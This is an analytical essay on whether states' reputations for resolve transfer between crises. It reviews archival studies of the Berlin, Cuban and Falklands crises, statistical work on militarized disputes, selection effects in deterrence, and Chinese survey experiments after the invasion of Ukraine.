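The Cold War offered a better test. Press's 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, used American and British archives to study three crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, when Soviet leaders repeatedly made threats and then backed down. If Western officials judged credibility by past behavior, they should have believed each new threat less than the last, whereas if they judged it by power and interests, they should have believed the threats more. Press found that Soviet credibility grew. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Moscow threatened to attack Berlin if the United States used force against Cuba. American policymakers, who worried constantly about their own reputations, took this threat seriously despite the long history of Soviet bluster over the city.

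This is probably the best single piece of evidence against transfer, since the two theories predicted opposite changes in Soviet credibility and the one that assumes transfer was wrong. Transfer should also have been easiest here, because the same opponents were quarrelling over the same city within four years. But the bluffs may have slowed the growth of Soviet credibility, if increasing Soviet power outweighed the damage they did. Officials could also take a threat seriously without thinking it likely. An official who saw a one in ten chance that the Soviet threat to Berlin was real would still have planned around it, because the result could have been nuclear war.

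Harvey and Mitton object that Press, Mercer and Hopf refuted a theory nobody holds. They know of no prominent deterrence theorist who claims that past behaviour alone determines credibility, or that a state's conduct in its last crisis should govern everyone's expectations of it. They are right that the historical studies tested an extreme version of the theory. But Press reported almost no sign that past conduct informed leaders' judgements, and we would expect some sign even if past conduct were only one factor alongside power and interests, as a moderate theory holds.

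Shiping Tang went further than the other sceptics. He argued that reputations for resolve can't form at all, because the international system is anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them. Roughly, he reasoned that a government with nobody to rescue it has to prepare for the worst, so it assumes that adversaries are resolute and that allies may desert it, whatever either has done before. Tang called policymakers' preoccupation with reputation a "cult", which at least begins to explain why leaders would care so much about something that, in his view, doesn't exist. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo consider the other sceptics weak on this point. But Tang's argument would seem to rule out reputations in government borrowing and alliances too, and researchers have found that reputations matter in both.

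### What leaders leave unsaid

The main reply to the historical studies, from Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, is that even if reputations matter, researchers may find very little evidence of this in the documents.

Their first reason is that past conduct affects expectations by changing what observers believe about a state's interests. A government that yields over an island reveals that it doesn't value the island much, or that it dreads the losses a war would bring. An opponent who has learned this may later tell colleagues only that "they don't care enough to fight". A researcher following Press's method would count the remark as evidence that leaders judge by present interests, although the belief came from past conduct. Press briefly accepts that if a leader used an adversary's record to assess its interests or military power, this would show that reputations matter. But *Revisiting Reputation*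 argues that in practice he looked mainly at whether leaders cited earlier crises.

The second reason is timing. Once a crisis begins, leaders have fresh information, such as troop movements and the opponent's replies to their demands. They already knew the opponent's record and considered it when deciding whether to start a confrontation. The record's effect should therefore be easiest to see in general deterrence, before there is a crisis to study.

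The Falklands War fits both points. The Argentines discussed the precedents of Suez and Rhodesia only before the invasion. Between the landing and the arrival of the British task force, their representatives kept saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to go to war, which sounds like a pure judgement of interests. A historian who read only the papers from those weeks would find no direct evidence that Britain's reputation had influenced them. The Argentines then learned that the British did not see the Falklands as a colony like the others.

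The example shows that the indirect route exists, but not how often leaders take it. Its main source is a retrospective summary of what the foreign minister, Costa Méndez, had thought, not a record of the junta's meetings. A minister explaining a disastrous war has some motive to say that Britain's history misled him.

Dafoe and colleagues add two problems that affect all these studies. First, people seldom state what everyone in the room already knows. If a whole cabinet believes that a rival always backs down, its minutes may never mention it. Second, selection skews the evidence. Leaders who fear for their reputations avoid retreating where it would hurt them most, so the retreats that historians can study are disproportionately the ones that leaders expected to do little harm. Even if these retreats did little damage, the ones leaders avoided might have done more.

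An example with invented numbers shows how much weight to give archives that don't mention past conduct. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that past conduct matters to leaders and that it doesn't. The chance that the papers from a given crisis never mention it is 60 percent if it matters, for the reasons above, and 95 percent if it doesn't. After one crisis with no mention, the reader should lower the probability that past conduct matters from 0.5 to about 0.39. After three, it should be about 0.2, if each crisis was an independent test.

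The findings of Hopf, Mercer and Press aren't fully independent. Dafoe and colleagues stress that all three used much the same method, so any flaw in it could have affected all of their results. If officials generally don't write down beliefs they share, each additional crisis adds less evidence than the calculation suggests. A sensible reader would still move some way toward the sceptics, because cabinets argue at length about what an opponent will do, and it would be odd if a consideration that strongly influenced them almost never came up.

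If we accept the critics' argument, no archive could count against the theory, because leaders who mention the past confirm that reputations matter, and leaders who don't are assumed to have absorbed the lesson earlier. The Berlin crises are valuable because they avoid this problem. If the theory were right, years of bluffing should have lowered Western estimates of how much the Soviet Union would risk for Berlin, whether or not anybody mentioned the bluffs, but they rose. For most other crises, a researcher would need papers from the quiet years beforehand, when governments were forming their opinions. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoided the problem differently, by looking at which states other countries later challenged.

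### Leaders who did cite the past

Saddam Hussein is the best example of a leader who talked openly about an opponent's record. He observed that the United States had left Lebanon "immediately when some marines were killed", and he called this kind of reaction the Achilles heel of a strong man. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, his opinion grew stronger because the United States decided not to march on Baghdad in 1991, withdrew from Somalia after 1993 and was reluctant to risk casualties over Kosovo in 1999. He thought differently of Iran, which had fought him for eight years with less military skill but far more willingness to accept losses.

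Saddam distinguished between countries by their past actions, several of which involved other opponents in other regions. This is transfer by any definition. It also fits poorly with Mercer's argument that leaders explain welcome behavior by circumstances rather than character. An American withdrawal from Lebanon was presumably welcome in Baghdad, yet Saddam explained it by American character.

Scholars disagree more about what Saddam concluded. Harvey and Mitton cite Iraqi records of his comments as evidence that he thought Americans could not bear casualties. They argue that in 2003 he expected air strikes without an invasion, as in 1998, or at worst an invasion that stopped short of Baghdad, as in 1991. In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues instead that Saddam believed the United States would take military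 action and chose to resist anyway. She had found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to change course. Since the end of the Cold War, these threats have still failed more often than not, which suggests that a record of following through is not enough to make them work.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we break resolve into parts, as Pfundstein Chamberlain proposes. A state may be willing to start military action, to bear losses once fighting is under way, or to inflict great violence on its opponent, and may be willing to do one without the others. Saddam could have thought the Americans were ready to bomb him but not to take the losses that overthrowing him would require. Both beliefs would fit the record as he saw it. A country that bombs weak opponents to prove its resolve may therefore build a reputation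 only for being willing to bomb, which is of limited use against someone who thinks he can survive it.

The evidence about the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic is similar but weaker. Late in 1998, the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned him that he faced massive bombing if he rejected the American proposal on Kosovo. Milosevic replied that he was sure the bombing would be "very polite". The following March he told the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, that he could stand a great deal of death and the West could not. Harvey and Mitton link this confidence to years of missed deadlines and limited air strikes, above all in Bosnia. But Milosevic was speaking to opponents who were threatening him, so he had reason to sound unafraid. Notes of what he told his own generals would be much stronger evidence.

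Harvey and Mitton infer beliefs from behaviour in some of their other cases. In August and September 1995, the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladic accepted two of NATO's three main demands after a first round of air strikes, but agreed to pull his heavy weapons back from Sarajevo only after a second. They attribute the delay to NATO's habit of ending its bombing early. But he may equally have held out on the third demand because he needed those weapons most.

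Harvey and Mitton's account of Syria has the same weakness. In 2013, after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people, the United States threatened air strikes and Bashar al-Assad agreed to give up his declared chemical weapons. Harvey and Mitton argue that American interests in Syria were too slight to make the threat credible, so memories of Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Libya must have. This argument by elimination offers no record of Assad or Vladimir Putin reasoning this way, and American air power could have frightened Assad even if he had ignored earlier wars. Harvey and Mitton concede that unless scholars specify in advance how much weight reputation carries, they could explain any outcome afterwards with a different mixture of reputation, interests and power.

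War on the Rocks quotes Fyodor Lukyanov, the editor of a Russian foreign policy journal, on whether a strong observer draws conclusions from how the United States deals with weak opponents. He called it senseless to think that Obama's decision not to bomb Syria had emboldened Putin to invade Ukraine, because Russia is a nuclear superpower. Lukyanov applies to a rival the same point that Downs and Jones made about the Balkans. This is a commentator's opinion, though, and Russian commentators have little reason to say that their president acts only when he senses American weakness.

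Argentina's junta, Milosevic and Saddam all underestimated a stronger opponent's willingness to fight, and all suffered for it. These cases do not show that inferences from past conduct are usually wrong, because a government that correctly expects an opponent to fight will often leave it alone, and historians will have no crisis to write about. The wars that do occur are therefore mostly cases of misjudgement, whatever the judgements were based on.

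### Khrushchev's view of two presidents

Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) studies the reputations of individual leaders rather than states. Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, describe its two historical case studies, which trace Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's views of Presidents Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy over time. Lupton argues that a leader's early words and actions matter most, because observers have little other information, and that the resulting reputation is hard to change.

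Eisenhower quickly established a reputation for resolve. Kennedy had campaigned as a hard-liner, but in April 1961 he failed to back his words with decisive action when US-supported Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. In Lupton's account, this gave Khrushchev the impression that Kennedy was irresolute, which lasted until the missile crisis eighteen months later and which Kennedy had to show firmness repeatedly to change.

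Press and Lupton reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about the same years, but they studied different observers. Press examined how American and British officials judged Soviet threats, and Lupton examined how Khrushchev judged American presidents. Western officials may have discounted the Soviet record while Khrushchev paid close attention to Kennedy's. Their tasks also differed, since Western officials were judging an established opponent with growing military power, and Khrushchev was judging a new president with no record yet.

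The reviewers admire the book but doubt that Khrushchev's opinions came from the presidents' conduct alone. Kathleen Powers notes that he emphasized Eisenhower's firmness over Taiwan and seems to have ignored his lack of firmness over Iraq. When Eisenhower held back at the Geneva summit, Khrushchev focused on the toughness of the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He behaved like someone who had already decided that the Americans were resolute and was looking for confirmation. Powers adds that the cases can't establish whether American resolve caused Khrushchev to back away from confrontation, since leaders may cite an opponent's toughness to justify a decision they made for other reasons. A mention of past conduct in the files is therefore ambiguous too.

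Lupton's account is harder to reconcile with Hopf's, since both concern Soviet observers and American conduct toward weak countries. Brian Blankenship suggests a way to do it, which is that how much an earlier crisis reveals should depend on its circumstances. Vietnam was far away, and the Soviets thought it unimportant to the United States, so leaving it was compatible with great resolve elsewhere. Cuba was ninety miles from Florida, and Kennedy had openly taken a hard line, so holding back there was more surprising and an observer could learn more from it. Khrushchev also had a stake in Cuba, which was moving into the Soviet camp.

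If Lupton is right, Khrushchev drew conclusions about Kennedy's nerve from the Bay of Pigs. That would make it a documented case of a strong state's leader judging another strong state by its dealings with a weak one. Lupton did not set out to learn whether the attempt to overthrow a small neighbour's government also made Khrushchev less willing to trust Kennedy's promises.

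## What happens after a state backs down: statistical evidence

Researchers can also study which states leaders threatened rather than what leaders wrote. If governments learn from another state's retreats, a state that has just backed down should face more challenges than a similar state that has not. If they judge only by present power and interests, as Press argued, backing down should not lead to more challenges. Researchers can also test how widely governments apply the lesson by leaving out a particular opponent or issue and counting the challenges again.

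### How the main study counts retreats and challenges

For *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used the standard dataset of militarized disputes, which lists 2,332 incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from verbal threats and border violations to wars. Each row of their data is a pair of states in a single year, with one as the possible challenger and the other as the possible target. France and Germany in 1905 take up two rows, one with each state as the challenger. The outcome they tried to explain is whether the challenger started a dispute with the target that year.

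They recorded which state started each clash because a government that has just backed down may pick a fight to restore its standing. If they had recorded only that two states clashed, such fights would have looked like evidence that others had lost respect for it.

Most disputes end ambiguously. A state that fights and loses may look weak but determined, and a compromise can reflect well or badly on either side. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used only the two clearest outcomes. A state gets a bad record if it yields without having used force, and a good one if it uses force and achieves all its aims. The dataset counts the Soviet Union's crushing of the Prague Spring in 1968 as a victory of this kind, so on this measure the Soviet Union improved its reputation by invading a small ally. That makes sense for a measure of resolve, but it means the results provide little evidence about trust.

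Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also tried a score based on all of a state's disputes in the past decade. It adds up the retreats, subtracts the victories and divides by the total number of disputes, with each dispute's weight fading over ten years as before. Suppose a state retreated last year (weight 0.9) and fought to a stalemate five years ago (weight 0.5). Its score is 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64, where 1 is the worst possible record. If it had four more stalemates from five years ago, its score would fall to 0.9 / 3.4, or 0.26, because the retreat would then look like an exception.

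The analysis controls for other things that make disputes more likely, including the balance of power between the two states, their combined strength, how democratic they are, whether they are neighbours or allies, and whether either is a major power. It also controls for how many disputes the target had been in over the previous ten years.

With these controls, a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to be challenged as one that had not yielded for a decade. This effect was smaller than the effects of many traditional measures of power, but slightly larger than the effect of moving from a pair of states with one full autocracy to a pair of full democracies. That is a respectable size, since political scientists regard the peace between democracies as one of their firmest findings.

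Most pairs of states have no dispute in most years, so a doubled risk can still be small. As an invented example, suppose each of fifty possible challengers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of threatening a given state in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 5 percent. If the state backs down and each challenger's chance doubles, the total rises to nearly 10 percent. A government might reasonably accept that increase to avoid a war, but not to avoid a minor embarrassment.

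### How far the effect carries

A state that wins a concession may come back for more, so the doubling doesn't by itself show that a reputation transferred to anyone new. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore reran the analysis without the state that had benefited from the retreat, and then looked separately at issues and leaders.

| Comparison in *Revisiting Reputation* | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
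| Yielded last year, compared with no yielding for ten years | Challenge more than twice as likely | Whether retreats matter at all, with old and new opponents mixed |
| The same, without the state that benefited | Challenge about 60 percent likelier | Transfer to a new opponent |
| Yielded over territory, then challenged over territory | More than fifteen times as likely | Carry-over within one issue |
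| Yielded over something else, then challenged over territory | Far smaller increase, p = 0.067 | Transfer between issues |
| Leader who yielded has left office, compared with leader still in office | No detectable difference | Transfer between leaders |
| No victory by force for ten years, compared with one last year | Challenge 50 percent likelier | Whether good records protect a state |

The 60 percent figure is the best statistical evidence that observers learn from disputes they took no part in. It also fits the view that reputations partly carry over, since states that had taken part reacted more strongly. But the figure averages the reactions of states of every size, from great powers to small neighbours, and covers only reactions to retreats, so it can't show what one strong state concludes when another mistreats a weak one.

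The gap between territorial and other retreats is large and statistically significant. The estimated effect of other retreats on territorial challenges has a p-value of 0.067. If there were no effect, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 7 percent of the time, which is above the conventional 5 percent threshold. The evidence that anything carries over between issues is therefore thin, but it doesn't justify saying that nothing does. Disputes over who governs a country gave similar results to territorial ones, but disputes over policy did not, possibly because that category covers such varied disagreements.

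Some of the fifteenfold increase may have little to do with reputation. Land that is worth claiming usually remains so, and a state can face several challenges over the same border in a decade without anyone changing their opinion of that state.

The failure to find a difference between old and new leaders does not prove that there is none, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say that further research is needed to settle whether reputations attach to leaders or to states. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found that leader-specific reputations matter more when leaders have more influence over policy. An average across all governments could easily hide this effect, because it would combine dictators who control policy with prime ministers who have little control over their cabinets.

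### Quarrelsome states and weak states

A state that is often in disputes has more chances to back down and is also more likely to be in another dispute the next year. This alone could make backing down seem to invite challenges, and it explains part of the raw result. Before Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for past disputes, a recent retreat appeared to multiply the risk by more than two and a half, and most of that effect remained after they added the control. The effect also held when they looked only at targets with at least one dispute in the previous decade, when they used the score that counts all recent disputes, and when they took retreats from a different dataset of international crises.

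The finding about victories almost disappears without the control for past disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo have a sensible explanation, which is that states that win wars tend to be in many disputes, and this hides the protection that winning gives them. Still, the finding is less robust than the one about the harm done by yielding, which holds with or without the control.

Separating resolve from strength is harder. In War on the Rocks, Pfundstein Chamberlain objected that the study measures which states won and lost earlier disputes, not what anyone thought about those states' willingness to fight. In her view, it shows only that states that are good at winning disputes are less likely to face new ones. She argued that reading the results as evidence about reputation requires assuming that all governments draw the same conclusion from each dispute, when the parties themselves often can't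 agree on who won.

Her last point is less damaging than the others. If governments disagreed about what a retreat meant, their reactions would partly cancel out and the average effect would be small. An effect this large suggests that enough of them drew a similar conclusion. But she is right that the conclusion could have been about the state's strength rather than its determination. *Revisiting Reputation* accepts that a victory might make a state look either strong or determined.

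There is some evidence that resolve matters when states retreat. A state that fights and loses reveals its weakness at least as clearly as one that gives in at once. If challengers cared only about weakness, counting states that fought and lost among those with bad records shouldn't reduce the effect of a bad record, but in some versions of the analysis it did. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite a 2001 study by Joseph Grieco, which found that states that had failed to use force in past crises were more likely to face new challenges from the same opponent, while states that had been defeated were less likely to. Defeat may have settled some of those quarrels, which could account for part of the difference, but the finding is hard to explain if opponents were only looking for weak targets.

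Temporary weakness could still explain why states that back down are challenged more often. Suppose a government is busy fighting a rebellion, so it gives up a border post to one neighbour, and the next year another neighbour threatens it. Both neighbours may have noticed the rebellion, and the second may have learned nothing from the retreat. The standard measure of power combines population, industry and military forces, so it would barely reflect the army being busy elsewhere. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, and past retreats still predicted challenges. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between pairs, such as a long-standing rivalry, but not for a few years of weakness.

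### The challenges that never happen

Older statistical studies looked at crises that had already begun and found less transfer. The best-known work is by Paul Huth, partly with Bruce Russett. Their main dataset contains 58 cases since 1885 of what they called extended immediate deterrence, in which one state threatens another and a third state, the defender, threatens to fight for the state under threat. Guatemala's threats against Belize in 1975 and 1977 are typical of the smaller cases. Britain issued a warning each time, and Guatemala did not attack.

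Huth examined how the defender had behaved in its previous confrontation, both with the same challenger and with other states. He found that only its behavior toward the same challenger mattered. The defender's threats were less likely to work if it had given in to that challenger last time, or if it had bullied the challenger into retreating. Huth explained the second result by the challenger's determination not to be humiliated again.

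Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, reanalysed the same 58 cases and found a flaw in this comparison. Huth had sorted earlier crises with the same challenger by whether the defender had bullied, given in or bargained to a stalemate. He then compared each group with cases in which the two states had no earlier crisis, but testing whether the defender's behaviour mattered required comparing the three groups with one another. When Fearon did this, giving in still looked worst, but differences as large as those in the data would appear about one time in three even if behaviour made no difference.

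What did seem to matter was whether there had been an earlier crisis. By Fearon's count, the defender's threat failed in 2 of the 18 cases without one and in 18 of the 40 cases with one. (These figures add up to 20 failures, although he gives 24 elsewhere. If the missing four all belonged to the first group, its failure rate would be a third instead of a ninth, and most of the gap would disappear.)

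Fearon attributed the pattern to selection, since researchers can study only the crises that some government chose to start. Suppose that 100 governments are considering challenging a state with a poor reputation for resolve. Eighty are opportunists who will give up if it resists, and 20 are determined. All 100 issue a challenge and the state resists. The opportunists give up, so its threats have succeeded 80 percent of the time.

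If the state instead has an excellent reputation, only 10 of the opportunists challenge it, along with 18 of the determined governments. The 10 opportunists give up when the state resists, so its threats succeed in 10 of 28 cases, or about 36 percent. A researcher who looked only at crises would miss the 72 challenges that the reputation prevented, and would conclude that it had made the state's threats less effective.

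An earlier crisis has a similar effect in Fearon's model. If two states once risked war with each other over something, each has reason to think the other cares about it, even if one eventually gave way. A government that starts a second crisis has usually taken this into account, so it is unlikely to be bluffing. Fearon added that his argument should be checked against a model in which crises repeat, since his own covers only one crisis.

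The 58 cases contain other signs of selection. Defenders were more likely to fight for allies and neighbours, so potential challengers had good reason to take those commitments seriously. Yet threats made on behalf of allies and neighbours were less likely to work, presumably because only determined governments had dared to start a crisis. Trade didn't fit this pattern. Defenders fought harder for their trading partners, and their threats on behalf of those partners also worked slightly better. Fearon called this anomalous and suggested that challengers might have overlooked what the trade implied about a defender's commitment.

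Selection also helps to explain a long dispute over the same data. Huth and Russett judged that the defender's threats had succeeded in 34 of the 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 cases as genuine attempts at deterrence and found at most two successes among them. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, pointed out that Lebow and Stein had excluded the cases in which a threat was not very believable, which are the cases where threats should work best because the challengers were often only probing. Huth and Russett (1990, online 2011), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, defended their results as very robust and criticized other tests for selection biases.

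The same reply applies to Pfundstein Chamberlain's observation that American threats have mostly failed since the Cold War, despite a perfect record of carrying them out. Governments that fear American bombing may give way before Washington issues a formal threat, leaving it to threaten only those that expect to survive the bombing. Her figures are a good reason not to rely on threats once a crisis has begun, but they can't show whether the American record prevented other crises.

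Selection probably explains much of why Huth's results differ from those of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo. Huth found no effect of conduct toward other opponents, and Fearon accepted that this counts against a strong version of interdependent commitments. But Huth studied crises already under way, when any lesson from the past had already influenced the decision to start one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked at whether a challenge happened at all and had far more data, so their 60 percent figure is better evidence about observers than Huth's failure to find an effect in 58 cases. Selection still affects their study to some extent, because leaders tend to avoid the retreats that would harm them most.

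In her 2002 book on deterrence among major powers, Vesna Danilovic found that a state's interests in a dispute were a better predictor than its reputation of whether it could protect another state. This partly supports Press's view, although the state's past conduct may have shaped what challengers believed about its interests. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Fearon's argument. If challengers could see in advance that a state had strong interests, only determined challengers should have gone ahead, so strong interests should have been associated with failed threats.

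She and Joe Clare later tried to combine the two. *Reputation for resolve, interests, and conflict* (2012) examined deterrence crises between 1895 and 1985 and found that reputation matters, but indirectly at best, and depending on the state's interests. A record of standing firm presumably does little for a state that plainly has nothing at stake. According to Sartori, Huth reviewed the evidence in 1997 and concluded that past behaviour was most likely to matter within the same region or against the same adversary.

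### How governments respond to the risk

Governments behave as though backing down will hurt them. Clare and Danilovic's earlier article, *Multiple audiences and reputation building in international conflicts* (2010), studied rivalries between 1816 and 1999. It found that states that had failed in past disputes and faced several rivals tended to start new disputes and escalate them. They seem to have wanted to repair their reputations before other rivals took advantage.

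Like Gorbachev's worries about leaving Afghanistan, this shows what leaders feared, not what their rivals believed. It also makes a retreat harder for a rival to interpret. A government that has just been humiliated might back down again, or it might be desperate to prove that it won't, so a clever rival could decide to leave it alone for a few years. But states face more challenges after backing down, which suggests that rivals usually expect them to back down again, unless a humiliated government's own behaviour provokes its rivals into threatening it first.

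Governments that face separatists have a similar problem at home. Barbara Walter found that they refuse one group's demands in order to deter others. This resembles the chain-store game, with the government as the chain and each restless region as a town. Reputations should transfer relatively easily here, because the same government repeatedly faces similar demands. Sartori mentions this similarity when she cites Walter's work as evidence for reputations. Researchers who later tested Walter's finding have disputed it.

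Whether governments refuse concessions for fear of encouraging other groups is a separate question from whether concessions actually encourage them. That fear could be unfounded if other groups judge a government by its army and finances rather than its record. To test whether concessions encourage other groups, researchers have to look at what those groups do after one of them has won something. The selection problem arises again here, because governments mostly grant the concessions they think are safe.

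Joshua Schwartz's doctoral thesis, *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), combined statistics on militarized disputes and party manifestos with experiments and historical cases. He found that backing down damages a state's reputation for resolve, other things equal, but that fighting can damage it as much or more if the public grows tired of war and foreign governments notice. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), this is more likely when the state tries to change another country's regime, faces little direct threat to its own security, incurs high costs, or is defeated.

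This fills a gap in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's comparison, in which only states that fought and won have good records. A leader deciding whether to fight doesn't know how the war will end, and has to consider stalemate and defeat as well.

### Conduct toward third parties

All these studies are about whether a state looks easy to push around, while Mark Crescenzi's work is more about whether it looks dangerous to deal with. In *Reputation and Interstate Conflict* (2007), he examined all pairs of states from 1817 to 2000 and found that a pair was more likely to come into conflict if at least one of the two had a reputation for hostility toward others.

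Crescenzi, Kathman and Long (2007), in *Reputation, History, and War*, explain how the measure works. Suppose state A wants to know what to expect of state B. It looks at B's relationship with each other state C, on a scale from −1 for extreme hostility to 1 for close cooperation. Militarized disputes lower this number, joining the same international organisations raises it, and both effects fade with time. A then weights what it sees by how much C resembles A, in foreign policy and in power:

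B's reputation with A = the average, over every other state C, of (B's relationship with C) × (policy similarity of A and C) × (power similarity of A and C)

North Korea, for example, watches how the United States treats Iraq because Iraq is in a similar position. It learns less from how the United States treats Canada, whose policies are very different, or China, which is much stronger. Each observer therefore has its own opinion of the United States.

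Suppose B has a very hostile relationship with C, scored at −0.8. If A is fairly similar to C in policy (0.5) and very similar in power (0.8), the episode contributes −0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.32 to B's reputation with A before averaging. But policy similarity also runs from −1 to 1. If A and C pursue opposed policies and score −0.5, the same hostility contributes +0.32, and B's reputation with A improves. The measure therefore relies on the assumption that a government thinks better of a state that is hostile to its opponents. This assumption closely resembles Mercer's argument that observers judge an act partly by whether they welcome it.

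Crescenzi and colleagues used the measure to study the outbreak of war, which they defined as fighting with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Their fuller analysis included only 271 outbreaks in about 615,000 pair-years. They found that war was more likely between two states when one had been hostile to countries resembling the other. This held after they controlled for the pair's own history, geography, major-power status, democracy and the similarity of their policies.

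They expected a record of conflict to have two opposite effects. It should help governments avoid war by showing how far an opponent will go, and so what bargain it would accept. But it should also make the opponent's promises of peace hard to believe, strengthen hardliners and make compromise look weak to the public. They concluded that the second effect was stronger. If they are right, governments use a state's conduct toward third parties to judge whether it will keep the peace, which is closer to judging its trustworthiness than its resolve. Their result is also evidence against Schelling's advice, because a reputation for violence seems to make war more likely. Crescenzi (2018), in *Of friends and foes*, likewise argues that reputations for conflict make crises worse.

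However, a simpler explanation for this result is that an aggressive state may fight one country after another without anyone learning from its conduct. The war study records only that a war broke out between two states, not which one started it, and it doesn't control for how often each state was in disputes generally. Weighting by similarity doesn't solve the problem, because an aggressor often attacks similar countries in turn. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accounted for both who started a conflict and how often each state was in disputes, so their evidence that observers learn is more convincing, even though it concerns a different trait.

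In an alternative analysis, Crescenzi and colleagues modelled the start of disputes and the outbreak of war together. Reputation had no statistically significant effect at the war stage, where only the type of government did. They preferred their main results because the alternative model showed no sign of the selection bias it was meant to correct, and because other researchers had found such models unstable. Still, a hostile reputation may help to start disputes but have little to do with which of them become wars.

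The measure includes conduct toward everyone, so it covers the case of a strong state that watches another mistreat a weak neighbour, but its formula largely fixes in advance how much that mistreatment counts. Power similarity is 1 minus the difference between two countries' shares of the world's military and economic capabilities, and even the strongest states hold only a fraction of the total. If the observer has 20 percent and the victim 0.1 percent, their similarity is still about 0.8. Conduct toward a tiny country therefore counts about four fifths as much as conduct toward an equal. This weight comes from how the index is built, not from evidence that great powers react that way.

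The relationship score also measures how hostile two states have been to each other without recording who was at fault, so an attack on a weak neighbour would lower the victim's reputation as well as the aggressor's. If a strong state broke a treaty or took over fishing grounds without threatening force, the dispute data would not include it.

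## How people judge foreign states in survey experiments

Statistics on disputes don't show what challengers believed about a state that had backed down, or whether they would have believed something else if it had stood firm. In a survey experiment, researchers vary a state's record and ask people what they now expect of it. Respondents read nearly the same story, but they are randomly assigned to read either that the state stood firm in an earlier crisis or that it backed down. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference in the story caused it. Suppose 60 percent of those who read that the state stood firm expect it to fight next time, compared with 45 percent of those who read that it backed down. The change in the record would then account for the 15-point difference.

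Survey experiments avoid two problems with the historical evidence: leaders may not mention what everyone in the room already knows, and cautious leaders avoid the most damaging retreats, so those cases are missing from the record. Researchers can ask respondents directly about their beliefs and include such retreats in the story. However, respondents who read that a country backed down may also imagine that it is weaker, in which case their answers reflect its strength as much as its resolve. Researchers try to prevent this by describing the country's power in the story.

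### From Ukraine to Taiwan

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, politicians in Washington and Tokyo worried that China would follow the example and attack Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims. Many people thought that a firm Western response might prevent this. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, divide that argument into three steps:

1. China sees how the United States responds over Ukraine and revises its opinion of American resolve.
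2. From this, China draws a conclusion about what the United States would do in a different crisis, over Taiwan.
3. Expecting that response, China changes what it wants to do.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A Chinese observer might decide that the United States was timid over Ukraine but still expect it to fight for Taiwan, where it has more at stake. Another might expect the United States to stay out but still oppose an invasion because of the harm it would do to China. A third might want China to take the island whatever the United States did.

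In March 2022, a few weeks into the war in Ukraine, Myrick and Wang tested the argument that reputations transfer with an experiment in China that varied the framing of the American response. As the argument predicts, a weak response lowered respondents' opinion of American resolve, but contrary to the argument, it did not change their attitudes toward Taiwan. This is the most direct test of transfer in the experimental literature, because the opponent and the region both change while the defender and its president stay the same.

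Unchanged attitudes toward Taiwan are compatible with a failure at either the second step or the third. If respondents thought less of American resolve but expected the same American response over Taiwan, the failure came at the second step, and the reputation did not transfer. If they expected a weaker response, the reputation transferred but did not change what they wanted China to do.

These results are also compatible with a small effect at every step. Suppose a weak response lowers the share of people who think the United States is resolute by 10 percentage points. If half of those who changed their minds apply the lesson to Taiwan, the share who expect the United States to defend the island falls by 5 points. If one in five of that group then comes to support an invasion, overall support rises by 1 point. Researchers would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to detect such a small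 change reliably with a yes-or-no question. The finding is good evidence against a large effect on Chinese opinion, but it doesn't show that nobody drew a lesson.

American commentators often warn that extreme partisanship in the United States emboldens its rivals. Myrick and Wang tested this in an earlier experiment with 2,046 Chinese adults, reported in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*. Half of the respondents read passages about this partisanship, adapted from Chinese media. Compared with the other half, they did not see the United States as weaker or favour a more assertive Chinese foreign policy.

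Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024), in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, changed opinions about Taiwan. They ran online experiments in China with 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 in June 2023. Everyone read an excerpt from Xinhua, the state news agency. The control group read about a festival, and another group read about the invasion. Further groups read about the invasion and either Western economic measures against Russia or Western military measures to help Ukraine.

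Reading about the invasion raised support for using force against Taiwan by about 0.2 on a five-point scale in both years. The share in favour was about eight points higher than in the control group, where it was slightly under half in 2022 and around 57 percent in 2023. Support for using force in general rose by 0.17 in 2022, but the 2023 increase of 0.08 was too small to distinguish from chance.

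This process differs from the one Myrick and Wang studied. The respondents had read about Russia attacking its neighbour, and some became more supportive of China doing something similar. They weren't predicting how Russia would treat China. Aksoy and colleagues also asked about possible reasons for the change. The invasion made people more pessimistic about settling conflicts peacefully, more confident of military success and, especially in 2022, more willing to call force moral. Expected military and economic costs explained less than 5 percent of the effect. The greater confidence could include a belief that the United States would not fight for Taiwan, but Aksoy and colleagues suggest another possibility, that respondents thought China could win while the West was busy in Europe. Respondents could think this without doubting the West's resolve.

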